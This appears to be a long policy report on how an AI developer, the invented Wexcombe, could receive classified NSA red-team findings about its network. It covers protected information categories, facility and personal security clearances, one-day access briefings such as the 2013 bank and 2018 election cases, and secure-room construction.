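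The regulator needs enough detail to follow the repairs. In the EU, the bank must submit a repair plan within eight weeks after the authority confirms that the test reports are complete. For each finding, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed repair, its priority and expected completion, the people responsible, and the risk of doing nothing. In Britain, the bank agrees its plan with the regulator, which then tracks the work for six to 12 months or longer. The bank must officially confirm when it has closed each item.

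British and EU regulators can use a bank's test results without publishing its weaknesses. British regulators turn the findings from many tests into an anonymised report on common problems and share it with firms they haven't tested. In the EU, the authority gives the bank an attestation, a certificate that records the dates, the business functions tested and the documents the authority examined. The ECB recommends using the attestation to help authorities in different EU countries recognise each other's tests. An AI developer could show customers or governments a similar certificate without revealing how the testers got in.

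### Why the NSA's methods don't fit

The nuclear and banking schemes both keep the company's weaknesses from outsiders while letting the company learn how the testers attacked. The NRC's mock attackers imitate a force that the plant's security staff may read about. Banks hire commercial testers and pay partly to learn their techniques. Wexcombe's testers, however, work for an agency that wants to keep using its methods elsewhere.

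Putting a restricted marking on one of those methods wouldn't solve this, because an engineer who has passed an FBI check and signed a nondisclosure agreement still may not read about the remote-access flaw if the NSA has classified it. The table shows how much of the Wexcombe test could be shared under restricted handling.

| Part of the test | Would restricted handling work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
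| The service account, its rights and the repair | Yes | These are facts about Wexcombe's network, useful to a thief until somebody repairs the account |
| The backup channel and the record of the transfer | Yes | Wexcombe already holds the record |
| The fact that an outsider could reach the internal network | Probably | Fewer readers means less chance that somebody connects it with the remote-access product and tells others |
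| The login record of 9 November | Partly | Engineers can promise not to pass it on, but they may still work out how the testers got in |
| The remote-access flaw, the setting that blocks it and the foreign group's habits | No | These give away the NSA's methods or sources |

A protected category could help most with the third and fourth rows. Without one, an official who worries about a borderline fact may mark it Secret because the alternative seems to be releasing it without restrictions. Sharing the fact is easier to justify if the official can give it to six named engineers who would face penalties for leaking it. But officials may also restrict harmless repair instructions, making them harder to pass to a contractor or enter in the company's ordinary repair-tracking system.

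A practice from bank testing could also reduce the number of secrets a test produces. When testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can reach the next stage. The testers record this in their report. Wexcombe could likewise start the NSA's testers inside its network, as in an assumed-breach test, and almost everything they found could go straight to the engineers. But this wouldn't show whether an outsider could get in, which may be the question only the NSA can answer. A sensible compromise is to run separate tests from inside and outside the network, starting with the inside test, which needs no secret tools.

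The NSA also cannot require repairs as a regulator can. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, and bank regulators can make unfinished repairs part of their supervision. The partnerships the White House has offered AI developers are voluntary, so if Wexcombe put off limiting the service account for a year, the NSA could do little except complain or decline to test again. Wexcombe could partly make up for this by having its board approve a repair plan in the EU format and asking for a retest by a fixed date.

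### Does any US category cover an AI developer?

No US category seems to do for AI developers what Safeguards Information does for nuclear plants. Two broader categories partly serve that purpose, but they mainly protect information the government holds.

Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is the label for unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires federal agencies to protect. President Obama created the system in 2010, and its official list of categories includes vulnerabilities in information systems. An unclassified NSA report on Wexcombe's service account would probably qualify. The NSA could then share it on condition that Wexcombe handle it under CUI rules, which don't generally require an FBI check. But the label applies only to information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or holds, so a Wexcombe engineer's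 notes wouldn't be CUI if she discovered the same fault independently.

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information is a category created by a 2002 law to encourage companies to tell the government about their weaknesses. It covers information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security. The law limits what officials can do with that information, including releasing it in response to a public-records request, but doesn't control what the company's staff do with their copy. The category also isn't an obvious fit for the NSA's findings, because the NSA produced them and belongs to a different department.

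It's also debatable whether an AI developer counts as critical infrastructure, which federal law defines as systems so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on the country. Developers can argue that they qualify because information technology is one of the recognised sectors. But a thief who copied Wexcombe's weights would leave every system running, and the definition concerns the harm caused when systems fail or are destroyed.

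Wexcombe can imitate most of the nuclear scheme by contract. It could keep a list of the engineers who may read the findings, have them sign confidentiality agreements, run whatever background checks employment law allows, and lift the restrictions as fixes pass retesting. The EU's rules for banks rely on similar arrangements. They require secrecy from the bank's staff but no background check, though testers have to supply CVs and references.

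A contract can't make a leak a crime as the Atomic Energy Act can, or give Wexcombe the nuclear industry's access to FBI records. Congress gave the NRC its power to demand fingerprints and extended it to more people in 2005, as the NRC explained when it revised its rules in 2008. An AI version of Safeguards Information with the same force would therefore probably need a new law. That law would have to define which companies and weaknesses it covered, and it should end the protection at some point after the repair, or developers could use it to hide their mistakes.

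Even under a new law, Wexcombe's engineers couldn't read about the hole in the remote-access server. For that finding, the company needs someone the government has allowed to receive classified information.

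## Clearing company staff and the company itself

Before an engineer can read a classified finding at work, the government normally has to clear both the engineer and the employer. If a former NSA officer joins Wexcombe, the invented AI developer, she can't read the Secret finding about its remote-access server at work until the company has a facility clearance, whatever clearance she held before. A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information up to a set level. The conditions are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part 117 of the federal regulations on national defence.

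### Finding a sponsor

A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a company that already holds a clearance must sponsor it. The sponsor writes a letter stating that the company needs classified information for a legitimate government purpose, according to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that introduced the rule. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so its letter would go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversaw about 12,500 cleared organisations in 2020.

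Wexcombe sells nothing to the government, but this may not matter, because the rule covers agreements as well as contracts, including research agreements under which a federal laboratory supplies people and services but no money. A red-team test could probably run under such an agreement. It is less clear whether repairing a private company's server serves a government purpose. The NSA could cite the White House's June memorandum directing the agency to help AI developers protect their technology, but the DCSA would decide.

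The limited facility clearance described in the rule seems to suit this case well. The DCSA may let an agency request one for a single agreement or circumstance. The agency must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk, and the DCSA cancels the clearance when the need ends. The company must still meet the ordinary requirements.

Applications often fail on paperwork. In March 2023 the DCSA was rejecting 53% of sponsorship requests and 70% of companies' first sets of documents, according to a recruiter's blog post, *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*. In March 2026 the DCSA was drafting a handbook to reduce rejections, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Funding lapses can also cause delays. In its *NISP Notification*, the DCSA told agencies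 that it would put off issuing most facility clearances until Congress restored funding.

### Managers and investors

A cleared company must have a senior manager with ultimate authority over the site, a facility security officer who runs the protection of classified information, and an official who watches for insider threats. All must hold clearances at the company's level and, barring exceptional circumstances, be US citizens. One employee may fill more than one of these posts. The DCSA can require other directors and major shareholders to hold clearances, or let the board pass a resolution that bars them from anything classified.

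The board can't exclude the senior manager in this way. At an AI developer the senior manager is probably the chief executive, who could block the whole company's clearance by refusing to apply. Wexcombe might get round this by setting up a subsidiary with its own senior manager, since the DCSA processes parents and subsidiaries separately. But a company can request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, so the engineers who repair the server would have to work for the subsidiary.

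The DCSA also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence, which exists when a foreign interest has the power to affect the company's decisions in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. Its remedies get stricter as the investor's power grows:

- If a foreign investor can't appoint a director, a board resolution that bars the investor from classified information may be enough.
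- If the investor can appoint a director but doesn't control the company, the board may have to include at least one cleared US citizen from outside.
- If the investor controls the company, it may have to accept a special security agreement, and access to Top Secret information normally requires a further decision that this serves the national interest.

Frontier developers need so much money that many look for it abroad. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI. Such stakes look more like the first case than the third, so they probably wouldn't prevent a clearance.

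A developer's customers may complicate its clearance more than its investors do. The form on foreign influence includes a question about agreements with foreign persons, and an industry representative said at the March 2026 meeting that answering it could take months of internal work. A developer that sells to businesses worldwide would have many agreements to consider. The representative also complained that companies had only 30 days to report significant changes, a deadline that would be awkward for a developer that raises money every few months.

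### What the company must keep doing

The company signs an agreement to follow the rule and accept inspections, which can be unannounced. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The company must also train cleared staff, run a programme against insider threats, inspect itself every year, and have its senior manager certify the result.

A cleared company must report suspected espionage to the FBI. It must also tell the DCSA about suspicious approaches to cleared staff, changes of ownership, and information that casts doubt on a cleared employee's trustworthiness. Engineers who have only worked at software companies may find that last duty uncomfortable.

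The main yearly cost is people's time. If the duties took half the time of a security officer who costs Wexcombe $200,000 a year, plus 20 hours a year from each of four others at $150 an hour, the total would be $112,000. These numbers are guesses, but even several times that sum would be small for a company that trains frontier models. A secure room is a separate cost, because a facility clearance doesn't allow a company to store classified documents.

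### Clearing a person

The employer starts the process for an engineer, and the government makes the decision. The steps are as follows:

1. The security officer checks proof of citizenship. The engineer fills in a long national security questionnaire and gives fingerprints.
2. Investigators check records and, where necessary, interview the engineer and people who know them.
3. Officials called adjudicators weigh the results against guidelines that cover matters such as foreign influence and money problems.
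4. If the decision is favourable, the engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness.
5. The company confirms that the engineer needs the particular information.

The head of the Defense Department's appeals office told the March 2026 meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. People who expect to fail probably don't apply, so the figure doesn't show how a randomly chosen engineer would do.

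The government can grant temporary eligibility, formerly called an interim clearance, while the investigation continues. It normally lasts no more than a year, and the person's record must contain no worrying information. Temporary Secret eligibility doesn't cover communications security information, which might matter if the NSA put the remote-access flaw in that category. The government can withdraw temporary eligibility, and the person can't appeal.

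After granting a clearance, the government keeps checking the holder through continuous vetting, which uses automated searches of records. About 984,000 people in industry were enrolled by mid-2026, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. An unresolved alert can delay a move to a new project. Cleared people must also report some foreign contacts and get approval before personal travel abroad.

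### Waiting times and prices

Published waiting times differ in whose cases they count and whether they exclude the slowest 10% of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) covers the whole executive branch. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives the DCSA's figures for company employees. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites the Government Accountability Office. The table shows the average number of days from the start of an application to the decision.

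| Period | Applicants | Cases counted | Secret | Top Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | All agencies | Fastest 90% | Not given | 206 | Homeland Security News Wire |
| October to December 2025 | All agencies | Fastest 90% | 92 | 205 | Performance Accountability Council |
| October to December 2025 | Company employees | Fastest 90% | 156 | 227 | ClearanceJobs |
| Mid-2026 | Company employees | All | 197 | 243 | ClearanceJobs |

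The last two rows suggest that an AI developer should plan for six or seven months for a Secret clearance and eight for Top Secret. They don't prove that the process got slower, because the DCSA changed its method between them.

By mid-2026, a Secret case spent an average of 59 days with investigators and 117 with the adjudicators who decide whether to grant the clearance. The DCSA explained in March that it had worked through a backlog of old investigations, which then went to the adjudicators. Investigations have become much faster, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026), but the improvement may not last, because the number of pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

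The investigation itself is cheap. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, DCSA (2025) charges the Defense Department $735 for a Secret-level investigation and decision, and $6,240 for Top Secret. Enquiries abroad add $990, and continuous vetting costs $94.80 a year. DCSA bills government agencies for all this, and according to another recruiter's blog post, *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, employers don't pay the investigation fee.

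### The Homeland Security route

The government has a separate process for clearing people at companies that do no classified work for it. President Obama's Executive Order 13549 of 2010 set up a programme for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private-sector bodies, and put the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in charge. His Executive Order 13691 of 2015 gave DHS a formal role in industrial security, so that it could share classified information about cyber threats with companies that run critical infrastructure.

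The company has less to do under this route because DHS takes on duties like those of a facility security officer. But DHS approval doesn't count as a facility clearance, and other agencies don't have to accept it as one. DHS must also coordinate with any agency that has an interest in the information, so the NSA would still have input on its own findings.

Under the eCFR rule, the Secretary of Homeland Security chooses the participants. The rule doesn't list eligible companies or give the number of people DHS has cleared. An AI developer might not count as critical infrastructure, and even if it did, it might have to wait behind others. In 2013 President Obama ordered DHS to speed up clearances for infrastructure companies, starting with those where a cyberattack could cause a catastrophe. His order excluded commercial IT products and consumer IT services from that priority list.

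For a single test, NSA sponsorship looks more promising because the agency that holds the classified information would also request the clearance. The DHS route would suit a developer that wanted regular briefings on who was trying to break into AI companies.

### Engineers from abroad

Citizenship limits who can apply for a clearance. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure is only a rough guide to how many engineers couldn't apply, because some of those researchers are citizens and the people who run networks may have different backgrounds.

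The exception for foreign nationals is the limited access authorisation. The DCSA may grant one when a foreign employee has rare skills that a specific government contract urgently needs and no suitable US citizen is readily available. A senior official at the agency that wants the work done must approve it.

Even a foreign national who gets an access authorisation can see information only up to Secret. The authorisation excludes intelligence information, communications security information, and anything the government hasn't agreed to release to the person's home country. An unpublished flaw that the NSA uses against foreign networks would probably fall under at least one of these exclusions. Foreign nationals can't get temporary eligibility either, so Wexcombe should assume that none of its foreign staff will read the Secret finding.

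Export rules can shut out foreign staff even when nothing is classified. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks.

The government's offer to help vet personnel could be useful. Under California law, a company that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee generally has to tell the employee and let them request a copy of the report. A witness told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that officials could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation on access. That would help Wexcombe choose which foreign engineers should work on the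 service account and the backup channel, but it wouldn't let the engineers read anything classified.

### Why one cleared person may not be enough

Even cleared staff need a reason to see each piece of classified information. The rule also forbids companies from building up a "cache" of cleared employees, so Wexcombe can't clear 40 engineers in case some turn out to be useful.

Clearing only the executives wouldn't get the server repaired either, because they couldn't tell the engineers which setting to change. One of the executives would have to be able to log in and change it personally.

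In 2015 officials complained that too few Silicon Valley executives had clearances. emptywheel's *Choking the Security State with Its Own Bottleneck* (2015), a blog post critical of the security agencies, quotes a CNBC report in which the officials said clearances would let them warn companies about hacks more quickly. One executive replied that clearances were "a pain to get", that the government classified too much, and that its intelligence was worth relatively little to technology firms.

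Both sides spoke anonymously, and each had a case. The executive had a point about general threat warnings, which a large company can often match with its own data. A red-team finding is worth much more because it confirms a way into the company's network, so the balance should be different. Clearance holders would still face another drawback described in the post, a duty of silence backed by the threat of prison.

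AI developers have since moved closer to the government. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Such work can give a developer a sponsor for a facility clearance if it involves classified information. But a contract alone doesn't show that a developer has one, and the rule forbids companies to advertise a facility clearance. They may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, so job adverts are probably the best sign an outsider can get.

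Former intelligence officers at OpenAI and Anthropic may be quicker to clear, because a new employer can rely on an earlier investigation if it is still current. Whether it is current depends on how long ago the person left government. At the March 2026 meeting, an industry representative complained that the government had given companies no formal guidance on its removal of clearances from former senior intelligence officials who sit on company boards. A developer that relies on one such director could suddenly lose its only cleared reader.

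### Whom Wexcombe has to clear

Only one of Wexcombe's three findings, the one about the remote-access flaw, contains Secret information. Suppose the company requires a second engineer to approve every change to an important server, as careful companies do. The table shows who would then need a Secret clearance.

| Person | Role | Clearance? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Senior manager for the facility clearance | Yes |
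| Head of security | Facility security officer and insider-threat official | Yes |
| First remote-access engineer | Changes the setting | Yes |
| Second remote-access engineer | Approves the change | Yes |
| Third remote-access engineer | Covers for absences | Yes |
| Other directors | Excluded by a board resolution | No |
| Eight engineers for the service account and backups | Work from unclassified findings | No |

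Five clearances would cost the government $3,675, plus $474 a year for continuous vetting. If officials had marked the whole report Secret, Wexcombe would have needed 13 clearances, and a single foreign national among the eight other engineers could have left a gap in the repair team.

The wait is a bigger problem than the price. The managers' forms and fingerprints are due by the 45th day of the facility clearance process, according to a third recruiter's blog post, *Getting a Facility Clearance*. An average Secret case then takes 197 days, although the first few weeks of that may overlap with the 45. If the NSA sponsored Wexcombe on the day of the test, 9 November, the clearances would arrive between mid-June and early July. This assumes the DCSA accepts the documents the first time and neither manager's case is slower than average. Temporary eligibility could shorten the wait, but Wexcombe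 couldn't count on it.

It makes more sense to start the clearance process before the test. An agency may sponsor a company at any stage of an agreement that requires access to classified information, including negotiations, and the DCSA can process the company's engineers at the same time. The NSA could argue that Wexcombe needs cleared staff to discuss the classification guide and the test plan. Once Wexcombe has its facility clearance, it could also hire an engineer who is already cleared, since clearances transfer within the Defense Department's system in about two days.

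The NSA could instead hire a company that is already cleared and send its engineer to repair the server with Wexcombe's permission. Nobody at Wexcombe would need a clearance. But Wexcombe would be giving a stranger administrator rights on the machine that protects its internal network, and the stranger couldn't explain what they had changed.

The engineer who makes the repair has to hide it from uncleared colleagues, who can compare the server's settings before and after. The engineer could change the setting during a larger overhaul and lock the whole configuration, so that nobody undoes the repair by accident or learns which line matters. The classification guide needs a correction before the repair. It marks the setting itself as Secret, so typing it into an ordinary server would put classified information on an unclassified system. The guide should instead classify the link between the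 setting and the flaw.

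## One-day access and classified briefings

Clearances for the five people Wexcombe needs would arrive seven or eight months after the test, and the security flaw in its remote-access server could stay unfixed until then. The government can sometimes grant an uncleared person one-day access much sooner. This is temporary permission to hear specific classified information. News reports often call it a one-day clearance, but it doesn't let the person read classified material the next day.

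### Two legal routes

Executive Order 13526 normally lets a person receive classified information once an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the information. Officials can speed up the eligibility decision or, in an emergency, skip it.

Agencies can speed up access by granting temporary eligibility. ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), a directive for the whole executive branch, covers "one-time access to classified information" when this serves the national security interest. It doesn't list an emergency as a condition for this access, so one-time access is probably the route for an ordinary test finding. Like other temporary eligibility, it isn't open to foreign nationals.

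The Defense Department uses the same name for a narrower kind of access. USALearning, a government training site, describes one-time access as a way for government staff to see material one level above their existing eligibility. The Defense Health Agency (2020) likewise offers short-term access only to people who already hold clearances. Wexcombe's engineers have no clearance, so the company should cite the ODNI directive when it requests access for them.

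Before the ODNI directive took effect, ClearanceJobs reported that the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office had used a "24-hour clearance" to bring commercial staff into a classified activity. It asked several times which provision allowed this and got no answer.

In an emergency, section 4.2(b) of the order lets an agency head or a designee disclose classified information to people who aren't eligible for it, to counter an immediate danger to someone's life or in "defense of the homeland". eCFR's *Classified National Security Information* (2010) requires officials to disclose the absolute minimum to a limited number of people, and the information stays classified. Officials must also tell the originator who received what, and why, within 72 hours if possible and 30 days at the latest. The Department of Homeland Security has a stricter version, reproduced in FindLaw's *Emergency release of classified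 information*. It shortens the final deadline to seven days, but lets people sign the nondisclosure form afterwards if officials have to speak at once.

The order doesn't define "defense of the homeland". If foreign hackers were using the remote-access flaw to reach Wexcombe's weights, an official could make a reasonable case for emergency disclosure. The case is much weaker if only the NSA's testers are known to have used the flaw, and an official who called every finding an emergency would be using the exception to avoid the rule. But the section sets no citizenship condition, so during a real theft it might be the only way to brief a foreign engineer who runs the server.

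### From invitation to debriefing

For a planned briefing, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The agency chooses the listeners by need to know. The company can propose names.
2. Officials run quick checks. An older federal rule on temporary access, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires at least a completed national security questionnaire, a favourable review of it and a request for an expedited background check. The ODNI directive cancelled the standards behind that rule, so the checks may now differ.
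3. Each listener signs a nondisclosure agreement. Its duties continue after the day ends, and it includes a clause on who owns the information.
4. Officials give the briefing in a place they control. In an emergency disclosure, the government must keep physical custody of the material in all but the most extraordinary circumstances, and listeners at a planned briefing should also expect to leave without notes.
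5. At the debriefing, officials remind the listeners what they may not repeat.

### What the banks heard in April 2013

Starting in late 2012, attackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic, which sometimes kept customers from using them. A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility, and US officials blamed Iran.

In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives and security officers temporary clearances and brought them to more than 40 field offices for a classified video conference on "who was behind the keyboards", according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management. American Banker's *FBI Gave 40 Bankers Classified Cyberattack Briefings* reports that Richard McFeely, the FBI official in charge of cyber investigations, told senators that executives from 40 banks had received classified briefings.

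McFeely wouldn't say what the banks had learned or whether Iran was behind the attacks. SecurityWeek's *FBI Promises More Cooperation with Banks During DDoS Investigations* adds only that the briefing was about the al-Qassam group and its campaign.

An attacker's identity doesn't tell an engineer which traffic to block. Schwartz (2013), in *FBI Briefs Bank Executives On DDoS Attack Campaign*, explains that the attackers had hijacked thousands of ordinary websites through known flaws and used them to flood the banks with traffic. A bank's engineers would have wanted the addresses of those machines. The FBI and DHS had collected 130,000 such addresses and sent them to 129 other countries, some of which used them to clean infected computers. The government shared the list so widely that it probably didn't need a classified briefing to give it to the banks.

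An executive could do more with the attacker's identity. A bank that knew a foreign state was behind the floods could stop expecting a ransom demand, plan for attacks to last as long as the political quarrel, and press Washington to respond. McFeely told the senators that the briefings had a more practical aim, to help companies "repel intruders". The group announced a pause in early May, but said it was making room for a separate campaign by supporters of the hacker collective Anonymous, so there is little reason to credit the briefings for it.

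### Briefing election officials

In February 2018 the federal government used the same method for state election officials, who had learned five months earlier that hackers had targeted 21 states in the 2016 election. It invited officials from all 50 states to classified sessions on a Friday and a Sunday, during their associations' winter meetings in Washington. ODNI called the permission a "one-time limited read-in for a specific briefing" (CyberScoop, *ODNI holds classified briefings on election security for all 50 states*). The sessions covered what foreign adversaries intended and could do, and how to reduce the threat (State of Maine, 2018).

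Few of these officials had a clearance that would have let them attend. Axios' *Nielsen* (2018) reports that in March the Secretary of Homeland Security told a Senate committee that only about 20 of 150 state and local election officials held one. DHS was sponsoring up to three people per state for clearances, and Courthouse News reports that the department planned to clear some of them in a single day.

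The Secret-level briefings disappointed several listeners. Washington's secretary of state, Kim Wyman, told Route Fifty that hers confirmed what officials already knew but contained little new information (*State Officials Want More Election Security Intel From Feds*, 2018). The day after the Friday session, New Hampshire's Bill Gardner asked DHS how certain it was that Russia had broken into the Illinois voter database. He may not have heard the answer in the classified briefing, or he may have wanted one he was free to repeat.

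In October 2018, DHS gave a classified briefing to election equipment vendors and other private firms (DHS, 2018). Congress later moved towards full clearances with a December 2019 law that requires the Director of National Intelligence to help DHS sponsor each state's chief election official for a clearance up to Top Secret when they take office.

Even with more access, it was unclear whether the content was worth hearing. HSToday quotes a federal official who told the DHS inspector general's reviewers that everything he could recall from classified briefings had also been in the news. That is one person's opinion, but it matches what Wyman said two years earlier.

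### Canada judges the disclosure

Except in an emergency, the American routes still depend on the listener's eligibility. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service can share classified information with an uncleared person to reduce a threat, according to a witness's parliamentary testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca. The disclosure must meet a legal test, which also limits how much the service can share.

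In June 2024 Canada passed Bill C-70, a law against foreign interference. It also lets the service disclose information to people and organisations outside the federal government to build their resilience against threats, with limits on personal information about Canadians. A Canadian Wexcombe would probably find this more useful than the older power to reduce threats, because a weakness that only friendly testers have used is hardly a threat. Neither power requires the service to disclose anything, so an agency that wanted to keep using a flaw could still withhold it.

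### The listener who can't tell the engineers

Someone with one-day access learns what the engineers need to know but is legally barred from telling them. West Virginia's secretary of state, Mac Warner, complained after the February 2018 sessions that officials had "signed our lives away" and couldn't talk about what they had heard, which he thought "made it worse than what we had before".

Before a classified briefing, an official can discuss a newspaper report freely. Afterwards, they have to remember which facts came from the newspaper and which from the briefing, and it is safest to say nothing about either. If Wexcombe's head of security were briefed on the remote-access flaw, he might stop discussing the product with his own staff, including problems he had known about for years.

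Wexcombe can avoid part of this by sending the people who will do the work. If the NSA agrees, the head of security could attend with the engineer who changes the server's settings and the one who approves the change. The engineers could then make the repair without explaining it to anyone, provided the NSA has corrected the classification guide so that the setting itself isn't secret.

Most of the protection around the server depends on people who won't be at the briefing. Wexcombe needs an unclassified list of actions for them, which both sides agree on before anyone leaves. The emergency rule already requires officials to tell listeners which information is classified, and the list adds what listeners are free to say and do.

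The NSA can draft the list beforehand, and Wexcombe's people can correct it during the briefing, since they know their own systems. Each line should give a result to achieve, the person responsible and a reason that can be shared with colleagues. Someone with authority to release the wording must be present, or the list will have to be sent away for approval and the staff will leave without it. This condition can be hard to meet. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) named "inadequate classification authority" among the problems that restricted CISA's help to election officials.

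Suppose that Wexcombe has three servers facing the internet, for remote access, email and file transfers. The agreed list might look like this.

| Action | Who does it | What colleagues may hear |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each of the three servers to the internal services it needs | Network team | The assumed-breach test showed that they could reach too much |
| Replace the settings on all three with new standard files, and lock the files | The two briefed engineers | Wexcombe is overhauling its settings |
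| Copy login records to a machine that the three servers can't alter | Logging team | An intruder could otherwise erase them |
| Install makers' updates on the day they appear | On-call engineers | Attackers study updates to find the flaws they fix |
| Send the NSA the final settings for a laboratory check | Head of security | The agreement for the test includes a retest |

The second line hides the repair in a larger overhaul. The overhaul must be real so that what colleagues hear is true. The list treats all three servers alike to avoid singling out the remote-access product.

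Questions will come up after the session. An update might reset the file, or an engineer might forget which of two similar settings mattered. The engineers can't ask a colleague or phone the NSA on an ordinary line, so Wexcombe should agree on a date for a second session before the first one ends. The Defense Department makes its own staff wait 365 days between grants of one-time access. That limit may not apply to company employees, but Wexcombe should find out before the update.

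If the NSA refuses a line on the list, Wexcombe finds out while somebody who can change the decision is still in the room.

### Do briefings persuade executives to spend?

A briefing might frighten executives into paying for better security, even if it gives engineers nothing they can use. This is plausible, because an executive may take a threat more seriously when the FBI describes it in a guarded room, but there is little public evidence for it.

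The 2013 bank briefings aren't evidence that classified briefings lead companies to spend more on security. Banks had already spent millions of dollars on countermeasures, and Schwartz reports that they still couldn't fully block the attacks. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what banks spent before and after the briefings, or of banks that attended and banks that didn't.

The 2018 vendor briefing offers slightly better support. Kay Stimson, a vice president at the voting-machine company Dominion, said that understanding the threats and the available defences "helps to inform important security decisions at all levels". But she worked in government affairs, said this in a DHS press release, and mentioned no purchase or budget.

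State election officials needed money more than persuasion. Route Fifty reports that the secretaries of state were already pressing for more federal election funds, and a software supplier to several states blamed uneven security largely on funding. Practical help may have done more for them than briefings. An earlier DHS Office of Inspector General report records 64 security assessments in 24 states by September 2018, plus 23 deeper assessments, in 18 states, that gave officials a prioritised list of repairs.

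Persuasion also depends on whether listeners trust the agency. On a CISA call before the 2026 elections, one state official asked why they should trust the agency when the Secretary of Homeland Security had threatened to prosecute election officials, according to PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*. Another said that it felt more like "security theater" than help. PBS doesn't say that the call was classified, but secrecy would probably not have increased trust. An AI developer in a public fight with the administration might distrust an NSA briefing for similar reasons.

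A red-team finding should persuade executives better than a threat briefing because it concerns their own company, but much of its persuasiveness doesn't depend on secrets. Wexcombe's directors could watch a tester open the dummy weights file with an ordinary staff login, as the testers did on 16 November. They could then tell the finance department what they saw, which they could not do if they had learned it through one-day access.

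## Secure rooms at company sites

A person with one-day access hears a finding in a government-controlled room and leaves without notes. A cleared engineer may want to read the finding on the day of the repair, when an update changes the server, and before the retest. Wexcombe has to decide whether its cleared staff need their own secure room for this. The answer depends mostly on how the NSA marks the finding.

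### A safe or a SCIF

Secret documents need fairly modest protection. A company with a facility clearance can ask for approval to store them in a government-approved safe. Cleared staff can discuss them in any room where nobody else can overhear. If the company has too much material for a safe, it can build an open storage area, a locked and alarmed room where staff can leave papers out on desks.

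Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that officials divide by source or subject, and a person needs separate approval for each compartment. People may read, store or discuss it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). In January 2024, the Government Accountability Office described SCIFs as the only places authorised for such highly classified information.

According to training slides from the Navy's construction command, NAVFAC (2022), an open storage area is "also called a secure room" but has different procedures and accreditation from a SCIF. The names are easy to confuse, so if an official tells Wexcombe that it needs a secure room, the company should ask whether that means an open storage area or a SCIF before it hires a builder.

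Wexcombe's classification guide marks the remote-access flaw Secret, so a safe would be enough. But the NSA may keep its best hacking methods in compartments. Findings that include those methods would require a SCIF, and Wexcombe's readers would normally need the longer investigation that goes with Top Secret, as well as approval for the compartment. The cheapest solution is to ask the NSA for a Secret tearline that leaves out the compartmented details, which could save Wexcombe from building a SCIF.

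### Building to Directive 705

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive 705* (2010) sets uniform physical and technical requirements for SCIFs. The details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). One aim of the uniform requirements, according to a presentation from the engineers' society SAME (2024), was to let all the intelligence agencies accept each other's rooms. Officials update the specifications continually under ODNI's *ICS 705-1*, so an architect should ask for the current version.

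ODNI's *Report on Common Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility* (2020) states that every SCIF must have a sponsoring government agency. The sponsor normally sets out its security requirements in DD Form 254, which is attached to a classified contract. Adamo Security, a firm that builds SCIFs, explains that the government then assigns an accrediting official, who must approve the project before construction begins. A company that builds without this approval does so "on risk", because the government has no obligation to accredit the result even if it meets every standard.

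Wexcombe has no contract, which could be a serious obstacle. ODNI ties accreditation to contracts because each contract needs different safeguards, and because a room granted for no specific reason would give one company an unfair advantage. But ODNI said it was open to other approaches based on "a certified need to the Government". The NSA would have to certify that helping Wexcombe repair its server is such a need.

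Only US firms and citizens may build the secure room, according to the engineer Josh Foerschler. The table describes the main features they have to include.

| Feature | Typical requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | Run from the true floor to the true ceiling, usually with three layers of plasterboard | Someone climbing over a false ceiling or cutting through unnoticed |
| Door | Closes by itself and has an approved combination lock | Someone slipping in, or picking an ordinary lock |
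| Air ducts | Bars across large openings | Someone crawling through |
| Sound | Nobody outside can understand normal speech inside, with a higher standard for rooms that use loudspeakers | Eavesdropping |
| Radio | Shielding, such as foil in the walls, where a government specialist thinks it necessary | Equipment nearby picking up stray signals from computers |
| Alarms | Motion detectors and door sensors, with people who can respond within minutes | A break-in at night |

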